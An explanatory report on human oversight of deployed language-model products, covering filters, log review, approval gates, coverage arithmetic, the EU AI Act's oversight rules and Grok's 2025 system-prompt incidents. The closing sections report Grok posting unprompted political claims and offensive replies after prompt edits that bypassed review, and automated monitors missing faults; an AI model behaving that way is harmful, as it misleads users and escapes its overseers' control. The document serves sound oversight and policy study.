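# Human oversight of deployed language-model products: what each layer catches and how it compares with the EU AI Act

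## How people oversee a live language-model product

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that generates text piece by piece, using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Companies and public bodies build LLMs into chatbots, writing assistants and customer-service tools, which become deployed LLM products once real users rely on them. Users type things nobody foresaw, and the model answers more of them than any staff could read. Testing before launch can reduce this problem for the operator but not remove it.

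In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention, and they judge it by whether harm becomes rarer or less severe. By that standard, a log that nobody reads does not count as oversight, and neither does review by someone who can see a fault but has no authority to act on it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but most general chatbots are not classed as high-risk.

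### The path of a message

In a hypothetical case, a city housing office runs a chatbot for tenants, and a tenant types, "My landlord kept my deposit. How long do I have to complain?"

The product adds a system prompt before her message and sends both to the model. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator wrote and that she normally never sees. The housing office's prompt might limit the bot to questions about renting, point it to the office's own guidance and give a phone number for emergencies.

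An input filter checks the user's message before the model processes it, and an output filter similarly checks the model's reply. Many filters are classifiers, automated models that sort text into categories such as "possible threat of violence". Microsoft, which offers models to other companies through its Azure cloud service, runs both the prompt and the reply through a group of classifiers. *PLLuM* (2025), a paper on a family of Polish language models, describes a separate program called Guard that handles all traffic between the user and the model. If a check fails, Guard can send the model an internal request to correct the reply, then check the new version before passing it on. It can also substitute a fixed text.

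A filter can do more than block a reply. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that detect likely attempts to produce spam or malware and trigger extra instructions in the system prompt, so that the model answers differently. Anthropic stops the reply altogether only in a narrow set of cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of models behind ChatGPT, describes a check that runs while the model is writing. Classifiers track the model's internal activity, and if the pattern suggests harmful content, the text stops appearing on the user's screen while a second check runs. If the second check confirms the harm, the answer ends there.

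The tenant reads the answer and may act on it. The product logs the exchange. A staff member may later open it, typically because a classifier, a rule or a user has flagged the conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes the same order, with automated systems flagging an account or conversation and trained staff then assessing it in context.

| Stage | What a person can do there | When |
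|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Write or rewrite the instructions | Before the exchange |
| Input filter | Choose the categories and set the thresholds | Before the exchange |
| Model | Choose the version, delay or reverse an update | Before the exchange |
| Output filter | Set thresholds; in some products, approve the answer | Before the exchange; during it, if the answer waits for approval |
| User | Doubt the answer, ask again, rate it, complain | During the exchange or afterwards |
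| Stored log | Decide which conversations somebody will read | Afterwards |
| Staff | Warn a user, close an account, correct the prompt | Usually afterwards |

In an ordinary chatbot, filters run automatically, and no staff member is involved between the user pressing Enter and the answer appearing. Human judgment still affects the filtering because someone chose the score at which each filter reacts. That choice trades false positives (harmless cases that get flagged) against false negatives (harmful cases that don't). In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability for LLM applications, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) discuss this choice for detectors of made-up facts and treat it as a decision that someone has to justify on the record.

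### Five layers

An oversight layer is a way for people to steer, monitor, correct or stop a live product. Five layers matter most for chatbots and assistants.

The system prompt is quick to change, but the model may not follow it perfectly. Topic limits are rules or filters that keep a product to certain subjects or make it decline others. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools*, a help page for companies that build on Claude, suggests a strict form, in which users choose from a limited set of prompts or the model works only with a fixed set of documents.

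In log review, staff or contractors read stored conversations after they happen. Privacy can limit this review. In *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024), 26 people building LLM features at Microsoft described their work, and a recurring complaint was that they could not look at customers' conversations. Some teams used a second language model to grade the conversations instead. Microsoft also lets approved Azure customers opt for modified abuse monitoring, under which its staff do not review flagged material, so log review by Microsoft catches nothing for those customers.

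User feedback consists of ratings and complaints. Its great advantage is that it comes from the person who read the answer, but the Microsoft teams reported that very few users ever press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

Prior approval means a person must accept an output or an action before it takes effect, as when a clerk checks a drafted letter before sending it. When a product operates a computer for the user, the user gives the approval. OpenAI trained the GPT-5.6 models to follow a confirmation policy for high-risk actions, and it places that policy in the system message. The approval step therefore depends on the model following a written instruction to ask the user.

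Nahar and colleagues report that every Microsoft team needed clearance from an internal Deployment Safety Board before it released an LLM feature, and again after a significant change such as a new model. Teams also showed new versions to small groups first. These checks happen before the wider public receives any answers from the new version, so they cannot replace approval of the answers themselves.

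### In the loop and on the loop

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three sources that give people different roles: aviation, where a person has to prevent unintended harm; the debate on autonomous weapons, where a person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where people's corrections help train the model.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a clearer test, based on what happens if the person does nothing. If no output takes effect, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If the output takes effect anyway, but the person could have stopped or changed it, the person is on the loop and works as a switch. The two jobs can look similar. For example, a clerk who must press Send on every letter is in the loop, while a supervisor who has thirty seconds to cancel a letter before it leaves is on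 the loop.

By this test, most chatbots have no human in the loop, and any oversight they get is on the loop. Baum and Laux divide on-the-loop oversight by when it happens. Someone can watch live and step in at once, or read the logs days later, which is too late to change the answers already given but can change how the product behaves in future. People can also write rules before the conversation starts, such as system prompts and topic limits. Baum and Laux count writing rules as ordinary design, rather than control over a running system, unless people later review how the product behaved and revise the rules.

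A rule can apply to every conversation, but it covers only the problems its author imagined. Someone watching live traffic can notice other problems, though only in the part they see. Because live watching by people is expensive, automated monitors usually do the first pass. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this arrangement for the company's internal use of its model. Monitoring runs on all work in which the model uses tools, and it pages people who can stop a job.

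People in a position to oversee a system may still not pay attention. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approving every decision turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high, and watching depends on vigilance, which fades. Chaturvedi and colleagues separate ceremonial review, a formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning. They find repeated warnings in the literature that substantive review turns into ceremonial review when reviewers are overloaded or the text is fluent enough. Part of the cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without enough checking. Baum and Laux conclude that a person who clicks "approve" on everything without judging it is in the loop but is not an overseer.

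### Kinds of fault

How much a person has to see before recognising a fault depends on the fault. Six kinds come up again and again.

- Wrong facts. The housing bot gives the tenant a deadline that does not exist. Nothing in the wording gives it away, so a reviewer has to know the rule or look it up. Chat providers commonly tell users to check important information themselves, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes, which leaves the checking to someone who asked because she did not know.
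- Off-topic answers. The bot offers an opinion on the mayoral election. Any reader spots this in seconds.
- Harmful advice. A tenant smells gas, and the bot suggests looking for the leak with a lighter.
- Misuse by the user. Someone gets the bot to write fraudulent letters in the office's name. One request may look innocent, and Anthropic therefore condenses individual interactions into summaries and analyses the summaries together, because some abuse shows only in aggregate.
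- Slow harm across a long conversation. In the difficult test cases on self-harm and violence that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, typically no single message reveals the user's intent, though the wider conversation can. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced changes aimed at this kind of risk. The company had earlier conceded, as CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports, that its safeguards work more reliably in short conversations than in long ones.
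- A change in behaviour after an update. The provider replaces the model, or somebody edits the system prompt, and from that day the answers are different. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that a system can pass inspection one day and behave dangerously the next. A reviewer with one conversation in front of them has no way of seeing this; it takes a comparison of answers from before and after.

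### Coverage

Coverage is the share of harmful or faulty outputs that a layer reaches, recognises and leads someone to act on in time. Gaube and colleagues make the success of error detection depend on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer is able to identify them and whether the available interventions work. With time as a step of its own, that becomes a product of four shares:

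*coverage = reached × recognised × in time × acted on*

Each share is calculated only from the cases that remained after the previous step. "Recognised" is therefore the share of the faults a reviewer reached, not all faults, that the reviewer recognised.

Suppose the housing office's staff read a random 5% of the traffic. They recognise 80% of the faults in what they read, half of those in time to prevent the harm, and they act on 90% of the ones they recognise in time. They therefore act in time on 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 1.8% of all faulty answers. Out of 1,000 faulty answers, they read 50, recognise 40, recognise 20 of those in time, and act on 18. The other 982 get no timely response. Even if the staff never missed a fault, were never late and always acted, they would still act on only 5% of the faulty answers. An operator could truthfully announce that its reviewers catch 80% of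 the faults they see, but the public could infer almost nothing from that figure about the safety of the product.

The share of faults that reach staff equals the share of conversations they read only if those conversations are chosen at random. Flagging changes that share. A good classifier for threats might send staff one conversation in a hundred and include most of the threats, but very few factual errors, because it doesn't test for them. A layer's coverage can therefore be high for one kind of fault and close to zero for another. The time staff have to step in also varies. A tenant given a false deadline may have weeks, while one with a gas leak may have seconds.

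Operators use flags because violations are rare. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that family, would violate its harassment policy. At that rate, a million turns would contain about 86 violations, and staff who read a random 5% of the turns would have to read 50,000 to find about four.

It is tempting to add up the coverage of several layers, and it is wrong, because they often catch the same cases and miss the same cases. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) supplies real numbers from a test with 520 harmful prompts. Without a filter the model answered 349 of them, so 171 got no answer. With an input filter in front, the filter blocked 517 and the model answered 2. The two results add up to 688 prompts stopped, out of 520. At least 168 of the prompts that the model had not answered on its own must have been among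 those the filter blocked. (The filter also blocked 24 harmless prompts in a companion test, a cost that coverage does not register.)

The combined coverage of two layers is the coverage of the first plus that of the second, minus the share that both catch. Two layers that each catch half of all faults would together miss a quarter of them if their misses were unrelated, and half if they missed the same ones. There are good reasons to expect layers to miss the same faults. A false statement that breaks no policy passes the output filter. As Chaturvedi and colleagues observe, the log records that the model produced the statement but does not establish whether it was correct. Staff who read only flagged conversations miss every fault the classifier misses. The tenant does not complain either, at least until the real deadline has passed. Any comparison of layers therefore has to identify what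 each one catches that the others miss. Developers can try to make the layers' misses less related. For biological misuse, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards.

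## What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts begin to apply on different dates. Its requirements depend on what a system is used for. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring. For "high-risk" uses, such as sorting CVs, it sets many requirements, including human oversight. The provider of an ordinary chatbot mainly has to make sure users know they are dealing with a machine. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview classes most AI systems as posing limited or no risk.

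The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules and rewrote many of the provisions around them, but left Article 14, on human oversight, unchanged.

Most of the Act's duties fall on providers or deployers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its professional work. The tenant who asked the housing bot about her deposit is neither, and the Act gives her no part in overseeing the bot beyond a right to complain.

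### Which products are high-risk

A chain of shoe shops might use an LLM in two tools. A support bot on its website answers questions about deliveries and returns, and an internal tool for the personnel department reads job applications and ranks the applicants. Both may run on the same model, but the Act distinguishes them by their intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation.

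The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. One, based on product safety, covers AI that is a safety component of a product under certain EU laws, such as the medical devices regulation, or is such a product itself, if the product needs a check by an outside body before sale. The Omnibus narrowed this route. Software used only for convenience or non-safety user assistance does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. An LLM that explains a device's menus would not normally be high-risk on this basis.

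The other route is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the recruitment entry covers systems that place targeted job adverts, filter applications or evaluate candidates. That clearly includes the ranking tool. Nothing on the list resembles the support bot. The housing office's bot is also outside the list as long as it only explains the rules. If the city used it to assess who qualifies for housing benefit, it would come under the entry on essential services.

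A system with a listed use can still escape under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets one of four conditions. In a personnel department, they might look like this:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by vacancy number.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, such as the grammar of an interview report.
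- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence those decisions without proper human review. It might point out that one branch rejects far more applicants than the others.
- It prepares the ground for an assessment, for example by translating CVs.

Ranking goes well beyond any of these. Besides, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever condition it meets. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal traits such as performance at work, which fairly describes scoring job applicants.

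DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* reports that a hiring tool can be high-risk even where a recruiter formally decides, if its output heavily influences who advances. The European Commission applies the same reasoning to a system that evaluates jobseekers, which does not qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption because its recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see. Faegre Drinker's examples of tools that are not high-risk include a checker that flags potentially discriminatory words in job adverts.

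The provider makes this assessment itself, even though it would save money if the oversight rules didn't apply. If it concludes that a listed system is not high-risk, it must document why before launch and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. National authorities can ask for the documentation.

General assistants are harder to classify, because the same product can write a poem, explain a tax form and rank CVs. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an assistant counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because those uses are then part of its intended purpose. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote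 the excluded use. The usual statement that general chatbots fall outside the high-risk rules is therefore true only if the provider meets these conditions.

It is uncertain how firm that condition is. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission was due to issue them by 2 February 2026 but did not publish the draft until 19 May. According to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page, the consultation ran until 23 July. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) gave the end of 2026 as the target for the final version, and in early December the text still appears to be a draft.

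### How a deployer becomes a provider

The shoe chain could also make the ranking tool itself. It might take a general assistant whose provider has properly excluded recruitment and give it the system prompt "Score each application from 0 to 100 for the post of store manager." The European Commission explains in the draft that, under Article 25, a company may take on the provider's obligations if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. Because the test concerns the purpose, a paragraph of instructions may be enough, even if the company doesn't retrain or alter the model.

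A company also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system (unless a contract allocates the duties otherwise) or substantially modifies one. A company that builds its own recruitment system on a purchased model is a provider from the start, because it developed the system and put it into service.

The Omnibus spelled out that the original provider must give the new one enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide targeted access for testing. None of this applies if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one. The shoe chain in the example would then have a provider's duties but no right under that paragraph to the information it needs to fulfil them. A separate paragraph requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its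 suppliers, covering the information and technical access the provider needs, but a company that repurposes an assistant against its terms may struggle to get such an agreement.

### Article 14 applied to the ranking tool

Suppose the chain buys the tool from a software company instead. The chain advertises a store manager's job and receives 400 applications. The tool gives each application a score and a short written justification, and a recruiter uses the ranking to choose 20 people to interview.

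The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the full text as it stood when the Omnibus took effect. Paragraph 1 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use, so thorough testing before launch does not satisfy it. The duty falls first on the software company, because a recruiter cannot oversee a tool that shows only a list of names.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. In recruitment, the obvious risk is discrimination. The paragraph also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, a provider can foresee that a recruiter with 400 applications and one afternoon may well read only the top 20.

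Under paragraph 3, the measures depend on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build measures into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For instance, the software company could make the tool display the passages in the application that support each score, and instruct customers to have someone read a sample of the low-ranked applications. Either way, the provider must work out the measures before selling the tool.

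Paragraph 4 lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

- (a) They can understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies. If the tool underrates foreign qualifications, the recruiter has to know that. She also needs some means of noticing that scores for one group of applicants fell after a model update, such as figures across many applications.
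- (b) They remain aware of automation bias. The text singles out systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, and a ranking is exactly that. But the wording asks only for awareness. Hiding the score until the recruiter has formed her own view would do more against the bias than a warning on the screen, yet a provider could argue that the warning is enough.
- (c) They can interpret the output correctly. A score of 72 might be a comparison with the other applicants or a measure of fit with the advert, and the recruiter has to know which. The written justification needs care too. The model generated that text as well, and it may not describe what actually produced the score.
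- (d) They can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output. The recruiter must be able to move the applicant in 250th place onto the shortlist. Reversal gets much harder once the rejection emails have gone out, which is a good reason for the tool not to send them by itself.
- (e) They can intervene or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state. Here a safe state would mean that no automatic rejections leave the building and that unprocessed applications wait for a person. If the tool stopped after ranking half the applicants and the recruiter chose from that half, the stop button would have caused a new unfairness.

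Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of outputs that somebody must read, so a provider could supply all five abilities and the recruiter could still miss nearly every fault. If she opens only the top 20 of 400 applications, she reads 5% of them, and her power to override doesn't help a good applicant among the other 380. Reading a random 38 of those would help somewhat. If the tool had wrongly ranked ten people too low, she could expect to find about one of them, which might reveal a pattern worth correcting.

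Paragraph 4 also does not require anyone to approve each score before it takes effect. In Baum and Laux's terms, its powers to override and to stop are a switch. Paragraph 5 does create a gate, but only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from this rule as disproportionate, although these are some of the fields where a wrong match can do the most damage.

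### The duties around Article 14

Article 14 requires the provider to make oversight possible, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign someone to do it. The European Commission's *Article 26* page says the overseers need "the necessary competence, training and authority", and the deployer must support them. A trainee who isn't allowed to change the shortlist would not qualify. The shoe chain must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the tool and tell applicants that it is using the tool on them. If it has reason to think that the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. The Omnibus did not change Article 26, but added it to the provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines.

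Monitoring depends on records. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, unless other law provides otherwise. The Omnibus did not change these requirements. Six months may be too short in recruitment. An applicant rejected in January who learns in September that the tool was faulty might find that the record of her score has been deleted.

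Article 72 also requires the provider to monitor its product after the sale, by actively collecting and analysing data on how the system performs throughout its life, including data that deployers supply. This could catch faults that no single customer sees, since one shoe chain hires a few store managers a year, while the software company may have data from hundreds of employers. Under the Omnibus, the Commission no longer has to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan. Instead it must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for listed uses begin. The European Parliament and Council wanted to let providers fit the plan to their own organisation.

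When something goes badly wrong, Article 73 requires the provider to report it. A "serious incident" is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives these deadlines:

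| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after becoming aware |
| Death of a person | 10 days after becoming aware |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days after becoming aware |

Each deadline is an outer limit, and the provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the causes. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures.

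For the ranking tool, the most likely serious incident is unlawful discrimination, which must be reported under Article 73 within 15 days. That period starts only when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so it may never start if nobody compares the scores of different groups. Article 73 can therefore speed up the handling only of faults that someone has already found.

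The Omnibus did not amend Article 73 but changed who receives some of the reports. If the same company or corporate group develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the provider now reports to the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor. The AI Office also has exclusive power to enforce the Act against most such systems. A chatbot from the developer of its model normally falls under the AI Office, while a ranking tool that an independent software company builds on another company's model stays with the national authorities.

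Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement of any part of the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale. A user could, for example, complain about a chatbot that does not disclose that it is an AI. The Omnibus did not amend Article 85, but it expressly allows the AI Office to use its powers after such a complaint. Complaints feed into the authority's surveillance work, and Article 85 does not guarantee a complainant, such as a rejected applicant, a decision on her own case.

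Article 99 covers penalties. For employment tools, Glacis' *Is Employment AI High-Risk Under EU AI Act?*, a vendor's guide, gives a ceiling of €15 million or 3% of global turnover. The Omnibus extended fines to breaches of the duties to cooperate under Article 25. For "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized business, it set the ceiling at the lower of the two amounts. It also gave the AI Office the power to impose its own fines and periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day a company fails to comply.

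### What binds a general chatbot

The support bot and most general assistants face a much shorter list of requirements. Article 50 requires providers to design a chatbot so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and The Watcher Post's *AI Act, al via le linee guida sulla trasparenza* (2026) reports that the Commission published guidelines on it in July. If the shoe chain's bot introduces itself as "Anna from customer service", it has to be made clear to customers that Anna is software. Knowing this may make them more careful with its answers, but Article 50 does not require anyone at the company to read those answers.

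Article 50 also requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. Providers with products on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to every provider and deployer, whatever the risk level of their systems. The Omnibus weakened the article, which used to require companies to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. Companies must now take measures to support the development of that understanding, but they need not guarantee any particular level. Someone who reviews a general chatbot's conversations therefore has a weaker legal claim to training than someone who oversees a high-risk system, for whom Article 26 requires it.

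One new rule comes closer to requiring actual oversight of general products. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers products made for this purpose, but it also applies to a provider whose system foreseeably and reproducibly generates such material and lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to correct "observed or reported misuse". The possible safeguards listed in the Act's explanatory recitals include training the model to refuse, safe prompt design, filters on inputs and outputs, abuse detection and a way for people to report problems. Several of these are ordinary oversight layers of a chatbot. For this one kind of harm, a provider that has no such layers may not be allowed to sell its product.

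Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the model against theft and attack. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, notes that providers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and national authorities, much as Article 73 requires for high-risk systems.

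These duties concern large-scale risks from the model and do not cover most individual conversations. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which also addresses who inside a company is responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles that a provider has to assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people in these roles must have adequate staff, money, information and computing power. Article 26 similarly requires competent, well-supported overseers, but it assigns them to a system in use rather than to a category of risk.

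None of these rules requires the operator of an ordinary chatbot to have a person read conversations, approve answers or be able to override them. For such products, Article 14 can serve only as a standard for comparison.

### Dates, delay and the missing standard

Even for the ranking tool, Article 14 does not apply yet.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans; AI literacy |
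| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including Article 55 |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure under Article 50 and most of the remaining rules |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems generating non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, including recruitment (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

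The delay covers the sections of the Act that contain Articles 6, 12, 14, 19, 25 and 26. Incident reporting is in a different chapter, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page lists it as applying from 2 August 2026. But Article 73 concerns only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines them, has not started to apply. A provider therefore probably would not have to report an incident involving a recruitment tool before December 2027.

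The European Parliament and Council justify the delay on the grounds that technical standards, official guidance and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were all late. In their view, keeping to August 2026 would have raised compliance costs without good reason. Companies would have had to prove that they met requirements for which there was no agreed test, and some countries had no authority to assess that proof.

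One serious objection to the delay is that much of Article 14 does not need a standard. A software company can build an override function and a stop button from the wording alone, and an employer can appoint a competent recruiter. Missing guidance is a better reason for lenient enforcement at first than for having no duty at all. Meanwhile, applicants go through ranking tools for another 16 months without the protection the Act was due to give them.

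The delay also widens an exemption that can be permanent. Under Article 111, a high-risk system that is on the market before the rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The Omnibus moved that cut-off along with the starting date, and its recitals extend the exemption to later copies of the same type and model. A ranking tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore be exempt from Article 14 until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but systems for private employers have no such deadline. Neither Article 111 nor the recitals settle whether replacing an LLM product's underlying model counts as a significant design change. If it does, few exemptions will last long, because providers replace models often.

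Most of the standards are still missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested them from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then the extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management. Harmonised standards matter because, once a standard's reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider following it meets the corresponding requirements (the "presumption of conformity").

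Human oversight now has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3. It was previously part of prEN 18229-1, which an earlier list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité titles "Logging, transparency and human oversight". In CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) entry, prEN 18229-1 covers only logging, and that draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026. The human oversight draft was published on 7 August, with public comments open until 7 October, according to the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) page from DIN, the German standards body.

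The final text could follow fairly quickly. To make up for delays, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the formal vote if the comment stage ends with a positive result. Comments from that stage then go into the next version. If this applies to prEN 18229-3, a serious gap that an expert found in the oversight draft this autumn may remain in the first edition. Until the standard is published, providers have the wording of Article 14 and unofficial help such as the human-oversight guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor.

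## Instructions in the system prompt: Grok in 2025

The EU AI Act leaves the operator of a general chatbot largely free to decide how to steer it, and operators usually start with the system prompt. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how that can go wrong. Grok has an account on the social network X and replies publicly to users who tag it under a post. In May and again in July 2025, when xAI also owned X, the account posted replies that xAI later blamed on a few lines of instructions.

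### Text that the model learned to put first

An operator writes the system prompt in ordinary language. The housing office's prompt might set out the bot's role, its tone (short, polite sentences), the subjects it should decline (elections, other tenants' cases) and when it should refer the tenant to staff. The model receives these instructions and the tenant's message as one stretch of text.

No software checks whether the model's answer follows the instructions in the system prompt. The model mostly follows them because its developer trained it to prioritize that part of the text. The line "Do not discuss elections" only makes an answer about elections less likely, whereas a separate topic filter can block one regardless of what the model writes.

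*IH-Benchmark* (2026) separates two abilities. Instruction following is doing what an instruction asks, and instruction hierarchy is choosing which instruction to obey when two sources, such as the housing office and the tenant, disagree. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a review of nine AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, summarises the order of priority that OpenAI publishes and trains its models to respect. OpenAI's fundamental rules come first, followed by system messages, the developer who builds on the model, the user and default guidelines. Untrusted text has no authority. Within a level, explicit instructions override implicit ones, and later instructions override earlier ones.

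xAI trains Grok on a hierarchy too. In its safety framework, xAI (2025) describes system prompts as "high-priority instructions" and reports using one to tell its models not to deceive users. It does not treat that instruction as a guarantee. Its criterion for releasing a system is a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

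Prompts are attractive because they can be changed quickly. Retraining a model takes data, computing time and new tests, but changing the prompt can take as little as saving a file, and the new text applies from the next conversation. OpenAI made an emergency prompt change to ChatGPT in April 2025. Routine changes are also common. Anthropic publishes the prompts of its Claude apps, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed one update for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November 2025. The institute counted three by June 2026.

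### May: an edit that bypassed review

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account on X. In a statement printed by VentureBeat, xAI called the change unauthorised and said that it "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The topic was the claim that a "white genocide" is taking place in South Africa, which Grok raised under unrelated posts. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics.

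Users and journalists on X noticed because the replies were public. Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, wrote that he could not stop reading them. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and that somebody deleted many of them. It also reports that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before posting its statement late on Thursday. The statement gives a start time for the edit but no end time, so the public record is no more precise than "a few hours". xAI also never quoted the wording of the edit.

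The company did admit that it already had a review process for prompt changes and that somebody had circumvented it. In Baum and Laux's terms, this review was not a working gate, because the change took effect without the approval it was supposed to need. xAI promised three remedies:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review every change.
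- It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- It would set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed.

Outsiders doubted that a lone employee was responsible, partly because xAI had given a similar explanation before. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok seemed to play down criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin of xAI replied that an employee had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", and Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's chief engineer blamed someone who had come from OpenAI. The AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* records questions about why one company has so many rogue employees and whether its South African owner's politics had anything to do with the change, but credits xAI for publishing the prompt.

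No public evidence establishes who made the May edit or why. Grok generated replies that attributed the edit to a "rogue employee", but these are worthless as evidence because a model has no special access to information about what happened inside the company that runs it. Who made the edit matters less for oversight than the fact that it went live without a second person's approval, the second such change in three months.

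### July: old instructions return

The second incident lasted longer, and xAI explained it in more detail. The table uses Pacific time and combines three sources. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports the company's account, CBS News quotes Musk's remarks, and Madison Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (PolitiFact, 2025) describes the change to the published prompt.

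| Date in July 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 4 | Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok "significantly" |
| 4 July weekend | xAI adds a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims |
| Monday 7, about 11 p.m. | A code update brings discarded instructions back into use |
| Tuesday 8, morning | xAI notices the replies and starts investigating |
| Tuesday 8, about 3 p.m. | xAI disables Grok's replies on X, 16 hours after the update |
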